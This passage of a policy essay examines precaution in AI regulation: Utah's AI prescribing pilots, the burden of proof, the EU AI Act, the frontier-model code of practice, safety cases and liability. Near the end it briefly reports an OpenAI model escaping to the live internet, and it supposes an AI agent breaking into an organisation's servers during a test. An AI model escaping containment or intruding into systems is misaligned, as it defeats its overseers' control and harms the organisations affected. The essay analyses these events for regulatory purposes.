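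Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on its Mac computers and its headset, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*. The EU has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the Digital Markets Act, but not the Mac's. This suggests that the law did affect Apple's decision. The law did not forbid the product, however, and Apple could have launched it on the same terms for everyone but preferred to withhold it.

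The company may also hope to change the rules. According to van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman regards the delay as an attempt to put pressure on the Commission, and thought in October that another five months would be the best case. If a company prolongs a delay as a bargaining tactic, the delay is a poor measure of the law's burden.

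Even if the law caused the entire delay, the case would provide little evidence about precaution. The Digital Markets Act exists to protect competition. Data protection law is not mainly precautionary either, because it gives people rights over their data whether or not anyone expects serious harm. The European evidence therefore shows that regulation can delay AI, but not how much precaution does.

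### How often precaution turns out to be a false alarm

Supporters of precaution have asked how often governments have acted against a danger that did not exist. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms in a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, and concluded that only four had been correctly labelled. In most of the other cases, the danger was real, scientists had still not settled the question, or no government had regulated the supposed danger.

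One of the four false alarms was the American response to swine flu in 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The other three concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is not a good reason to avoid precaution.

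Their review shows that critics chose their examples badly. They had every reason to name the clearest cases of needless regulation, and nearly all of those cases failed on inspection. But 4 in 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because calculating that rate would require a list of all precautionary measures, including the many that nobody complained about.

A more serious problem, as with the PHP closures, is that people can't easily tell afterwards whether a ban was necessary. Suppose officials block 100 AI systems, 60 of which would have been harmless. Since nobody uses them, there are no records of safe use. A later reviewer might find enough evidence to clear three and have to call the rest undecided, so the review would count three false alarms instead of 60. Chemicals are easier to study because scientists can often keep testing a banned substance in the laboratory.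 Reconstructing what a blocked AI system would have done for its users is much harder.

The cases that supporters of precaution often cite have the opposite bias. Asbestos and leaded petrol are well known because they turned out to be disasters. Historians rarely write about suspected dangers that officials ignored and that proved harmless.

### Whether precaution can help innovation

The RECIPES project concluded from its case studies that precaution had positive effects on innovation. This is plausible, because doubts about one technology can help its rivals, as Stirling argued, and a clear safety rule can reassure customers, as the study of foreign apps suggests.

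But case studies are not well suited to showing precaution's overall effect on innovation. RECIPES chose areas where precaution was already an issue and there was enough innovation to study. Researchers can interview a company that developed a safer substitute, but they can't easily find someone who would have founded a company and became a teacher instead. The substitute also isn't a net gain if its inventors would otherwise have worked on something more useful.

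The economists who studied apps had the opposite difficulty, because they could count apps that vanished from a store but not the safer habits that developers may have learned. Both kinds of research therefore tend to find the effects that their methods measure best. The RECIPES finding is good evidence that precaution doesn't always suppress innovation, but it doesn't estimate how much innovation a typical rule prevents or encourages.

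### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Officials can sometimes reduce the cost of waiting and the danger of haste at the same time. On 5 October 2026 the American state of Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how the supervision loosens in stages:

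- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Patients can benefit from the first day, so they lose little to delay. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which also limits harm. The list excludes isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. The short list probably protects patients more than the reviews do, since it works even when a reviewer is careless.

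The reviews are good at catching common mistakes. If 1 prescription in 100 contains a serious mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one will appear among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance that one will appear among the first 500. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, these chances fall to 10% and 39%. This may be acceptable for skin creams, but a state that used the same numbers for heart drugs would be taking a much greater risk.

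Utah had already tried a similar design for renewals. An AI from the company Doctronic can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes the first limit as 250 renewals for each class of drug. Counting each class separately is the better rule, because 250 faultless renewals of blood pressure pills are very little evidence of how well the AI handles antidepressants.

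Like other staged releases, this pilot could move to its next stage before slow effects appear. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work. If Nolla's service attracted 50 patients a day, it would reach its 500th patient in ten days, before anyone knew whether the treatments had helped the first one. Utah could fix this by requiring a minimum time at each stage as well as a minimum number of patients. It could also randomly choose some patients to start later or see a doctor instead, so that researchers could compare the results. Without such a comparison, the pilot may show that the AI rarely makes obvious mistakes but not whether patients do better with it.

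It is also unclear who pays if the AI makes a harmful mistake. A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says courts have not yet decided whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Insurance gives an injured patient someone to claim from. If the premium rises with the number of mistakes, the company also has a reason to find mistakes early.

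## Who has to show that an AI system is safe

The evidence about a new AI system is often too thin to show whether it is safe or dangerous. The developer may then sell the system if the regulator has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe.

### The burden and the standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who has to show something, and the standard of proof determines how convincingly they have to show it. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that a program for reading brain scans is safe. If the developer must show that the program is at least 95% likely to be safe, hospitals can't use it. If the regulator must show that it is at least 95% likely to be dangerous, hospitals can use it, because the evidence makes danger only 20% likely.

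If the standard of proof is 95%, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof whenever the probability that the system is safe is between 5% and 95%. If the standard is just above 50%, the burden hardly ever matters. Moving the burden to developers therefore has a much larger effect under a strict standard than under a lenient one. The Wingspread statement moves the burden without setting a standard, so readers can't tell from its text how much it would block.

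Developers have the evidence, which is a practical reason to put the burden of proof on them. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) point out in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* that only technology companies hold the data behind their systems and know how those systems work. A regulator who had to prove that a system was dangerous would need the company's help. But a developer has little reason to search hard for faults in its own product, so it also matters who checks the proof.

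### Why nobody can prove that a system is harmless

A clean test record is only limited evidence that an AI system is safe, and no number of tests can show that the risk is zero. After n tests without harm, the chance of serious harm per use is probably below 3/n, because a higher risk would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record. So 3,000 clean tests suggest a risk below 1 in 1,000, and 3 million suggest a risk below 1 in a million.

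The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that nothing changes afterwards. In a hospital with ten connected programs, each updated once a month, something changes about every three days. If testing takes a month, the results will always describe an earlier version of the network.

In a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's second-highest court accepted that nobody can show a complete absence of risk, but held that governments may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. A workable law has to hold developers to a lower standard than proving that a system is harmless, such as showing that its risk is acceptable given its benefits.

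### The Commission's conditions of 2000

The EU's main guidance on precaution is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a possible harm, assessed the science as fully as they can and found that it leaves real uncertainty.

The measure officials choose must then meet further conditions. Suppose they suspect that AI agents setting drug doses make dangerous mistakes when exchanging data with other hospital programs, and they want a nurse to approve every dose.

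- **Proportionality:** The measure should fit the level of protection that officials have chosen. If a nurse's approval is enough, they should not ban the agents.
- **Non-discrimination:** Foreign and domestic agents that pose the same danger get the same treatment.
- **Consistency:** The rule should resemble existing rules for similar products, such as automatic drug pumps.
- **Costs and benefits:** Officials compare acting with not acting. Here they would count the nurses' time and any delayed doses as well as the poisonings prevented.
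- **Review:** They change or drop the rule as new evidence comes in.
- **Responsibility for evidence:** They may require the agents' makers to produce the missing data.

The last condition is much weaker than the Wingspread rule. According to the EU's official summary of the communication, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. When officials act on the precautionary principle, they may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case and never as a general rule for all products. No test can prove the absence of danger, so in practice this has to mean giving evidence that the risk is acceptable.

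Regulators do not have to prove danger. Druzin and colleagues quote a 2003 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed restrictions when studies are inconclusive, as long as the suspected risk, if it exists, would be likely to do real harm to public health.

According to CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, the Commission called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an entirely political responsibility" and added that the right response is sometimes not to act, or only to fund research.

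The conditions cover dangers to the environment and to the health of people, animals and plants. That includes the dosing agent but not a model that unfairly rejects job applicants. Much of what worries European lawmakers about AI also falls outside the conditions.

### How far the EU AI Act is precautionary

Vargas and De Gregorio observe that the precautionary principle is "not formally invoked" in the EU's digital laws of the past decade, including the AI Act. Environmental law relies on scientists to measure a hazard, while the AI Act mostly relies on companies to judge how their systems might affect people's safety and fundamental rights.

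The Act still contains precautionary elements, and Vargas and De Gregorio mention two. One is that the law presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer therefore takes on extra duties before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

The other element is the Act's list of banned uses, which includes social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, mass collection of face images from the internet, and predicting only from someone's personality or profile that they will commit a crime. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.

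These bans are strict, but few depend on scientific uncertainty. Lawmakers banned social scoring because they think it is wrong, so more data would not change their minds. The newest ban, on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, addresses a well-known harm. The ban on emotion recognition is closer to precaution, since lawmakers also doubted that the technology works.

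The burden of proof shifts most clearly for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, mark exams, assess credit or help run power grids. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess its foreseeable risks, including misuse that people could reasonably expect. It must also use suitable data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and test the system's accuracy and security. Finally, it must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

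The Act does not define "acceptable". According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026), neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines contain a method for calculating risk, beyond combining the probability of a harm with its severity. The choice of method can change which system counts as riskier. Suppose a credit system wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 100, a harm with a severity of 1, while a police system leads to the wrongful arrest of 1 person in 100,000, a harm with a severity of 500. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.01 for the credit system and 0.005 for the police system, so the credit system counts as riskier. If harms are ranked by severity first, the police system does.

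Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies the severity-first method. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whatever method puts its system in a lower category. Companies have an incentive to do this because a provider can avoid the high-risk duties by declaring that its system poses no significant risk, even if the system belongs to a listed area. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) found a similar weakness in an early draft, which required companies to reduce risk "as far as possible". It argued that this vague duty might encourage companies to fudge the limit of acceptable risk.

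Who judges the evidence also differs by field. A company that wants to sell a medicine runs the trials, but a public agency decides whether the results are good enough. Under the Act, an outside body checks some high-risk AI, such as many medical devices. For most of the listed uses, however, the provider has to show that its system complies and also decides whether it has done so, though officials can investigate later.

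Ebers (2024) instead argues that the Act lacks a proper analysis of risks and benefits and relies too little on evidence. Gasiola and colleagues reply, in effect, that lawmakers did weigh risks against benefits when they drew up the categories, for example when they exempted medical uses from the ban on emotion recognition. Both can be right, because a balance struck for a whole category can be sensible on average and still wrong for a particular product.

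### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that gave member states more time to set up sandboxes, also postponed the high-risk duties just before most of them were due to start. The table combines that law's dates with those in the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which the parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

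| Duty | Start date | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Most other rules, including transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
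| High-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | No |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 | No |

The AI Act's newest ban, on nudification apps, took effect in 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

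The AI Act does not yet require a company that sells a hiring model in Europe to show that the model is safe. The company still has to obey data protection and discrimination laws, but under those laws a rejected applicant or an official usually has to notice a problem first.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act, which makes "acceptable" much easier to interpret. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The European Parliament reports that the rest were still in development.

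Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real", because the demands on high-risk systems will be just as excessive when they take effect. The delay gives the standards bodies time to clarify those demands but does not reduce them. It also leaves applicants and borrowers without the protection for another sixteen months.

### What developers of the largest models owe

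Developers of the largest models have to comply with the Act before 2027. It requires them to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, and most of the leading companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, must still meet the Act's requirements.

Under the code, a company considers at least four dangers: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model and reports to the EU's AI Office. In the report, the company must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

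The code's introduction also mentions the precautionary principle, for systemic risks that nobody can yet fully assess because the data are missing or poor. The Act does not name the principle. The code uses its weak form and applies it to the models whose behaviour is hardest to foresee.

Someone inside the company has to be responsible for an AI system's risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the process works. The company has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

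European law also limits what officials may demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that a measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary and balanced. Repeating a £1 million test of an AI system's virus-making skills after a trivial update would fail at least one of these conditions if a cheap check could show that nothing relevant had changed.

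The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. About three weeks later, the Commission asked several companies how they were complying, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk (quoted in Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many safety incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

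The main weakness of these rules is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. An open letter that Uuk summarises identifies this problem and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for example about computing power and test results. This seems more urgent than adding new duties, because a report that nobody can check provides little protection and no official has to approve a model before its release.

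### The advisers' statement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published a joint statement. The Commission called this an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough and that the EU should enforce its existing laws without weakening them.

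The advisers say lower-risk uses "may progress more rapidly", but deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it, and they recommend continuous monitoring and reports of near misses.

Autonomy and reversibility are good criteria. The AI Act instead sorts most systems by purpose, so a simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while an agent that shops, sends email and negotiates on its own may not be, because shopping is not a listed use. Under the advisers' criteria, the agent would need stronger testing because of its autonomy.

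The advisers also call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. Read literally, this would again require AI to be harmless, which is impossible. But they ask for a proportionate approach, which only makes sense if developers may leave some risk in place.

Governments have made similar demands. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body.

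### American policy

The United States requires proof of safety before some products can be sold. According to AEI, a company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that the drug meets accepted safety standards, and officials keep monitoring it afterwards because trials can't reveal everything.

For general-purpose AI, the federal government has moved away from this approach. President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. His administration has restricted some models through export controls, but on national security grounds.

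California went further than the federal government with a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but they do not have to convince any official that their models are safe. The European code is stricter, since a company has to justify its decision to go ahead.

American policy may change again. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

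### How a safety case works

Some companies have begun to write down why they think their systems are safe. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now uses safety cases and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers developed the method for dangerous industries. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A short one for the dosing agent might look like this:

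| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will cause a serious overdose in fewer than 1 in 100,000 orders |
| Argument | An overdose requires two failures: the agent orders a dangerous dose, and a separate checker fails to block it |
| Evidence about the agent | It ordered no dangerous dose in 3,000 realistic tests, so its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 |
| Evidence about the checker | It blocked all 300 dangerous orders that testers planted, so it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 |

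Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/100 gives the claimed 1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system directly would have taken about 300,000 orders, so the argument saves a lot of work.

It also gives critics a specific assumption to test. The multiplication is valid only if the checker catches the agent's real mistakes at least as reliably as the planted ones. If both programs misread the same unit in a laboratory report, the checker might miss 30% of the agent's real mistakes. The limit on the risk would then be 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the claimed figure. The hospital should therefore have the checker read the unit from another source, and it should rewrite the safety case whenever either program changes.

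The escape of OpenAI's model in September showed how much of a safety case can depend on one assumption, in this case that the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption failed, every part of the safety case that relied on it failed too, however good the other evidence was. But because the assumption was written down, the company could see exactly which part of its reasoning was wrong.

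People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for so long must be safe. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake.

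A safety case is therefore most useful when someone with no stake in the release looks for flaws in it and can delay the release. OpenAI's reviews are a clear improvement on an informal decision, but a company that reviews its own safety case is still deciding whether to approve its own release. The AI Office could judge the safety cases for the largest models instead, since the report it receives under the code is already close to a safety case.

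### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability law is an alternative to requiring proof of safety in advance. A company may release what it likes but has to compensate anyone it harms, which gives it a reason to be careful. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues for relying more on liability and less on risk categories.

In the simplest model, a company compares the price of a precaution with the compensation it would avoid:

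expected compensation = P × L × t

Here P is the probability of harm, L is the loss, and t is the chance that victims can trace the harm to the company and win in court. Suppose a $1 million test would prevent a 10% chance of a $50 million loss. If victims always win, the test saves the company an expected $5 million, so the company pays for it. If they win in only 1 case in 10, the test saves the company an expected $500,000, so it is cheaper for the company to skip the test and leave people at risk.

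This is the main objection to relying on liability for connected systems, where, as the Swiss team feared, nobody may be able to trace the cause. Courts could in theory multiply the compensation by ten to make up for the cases that victims lose, but they would have to know what share of cases that is. The company would also need enough money. A start-up worth $5 million can lose at most $5 million, whatever a court orders. And a catastrophe on the scale that Taleb and colleagues have in mind might leave no court to hear the case.

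In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

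A revised law on defective products fills part of the gap. It covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

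The revised law covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the unfair denial of a job or a loan. It also lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could be important for a model that found its own patterns in data, because victims might get no compensation for the harms that are hardest to foresee.

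Several members of the European Parliament want new legislation. Uuk told Jahangir that they think the recent incidents show that people and businesses in Europe are not fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong. If an AI agent breaks into an organisation's servers during a test, the organisation has not bought a defective product, and it may never find out whose agent it was.

Rules set in advance can make liability work better. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which would help a victim, or a hospital with ten connected programs, find out which program went wrong. The EU has postponed this duty, along with others, to December 2027 and August 2028, so for the next year or more, many victims will have to prove their case without those logs.
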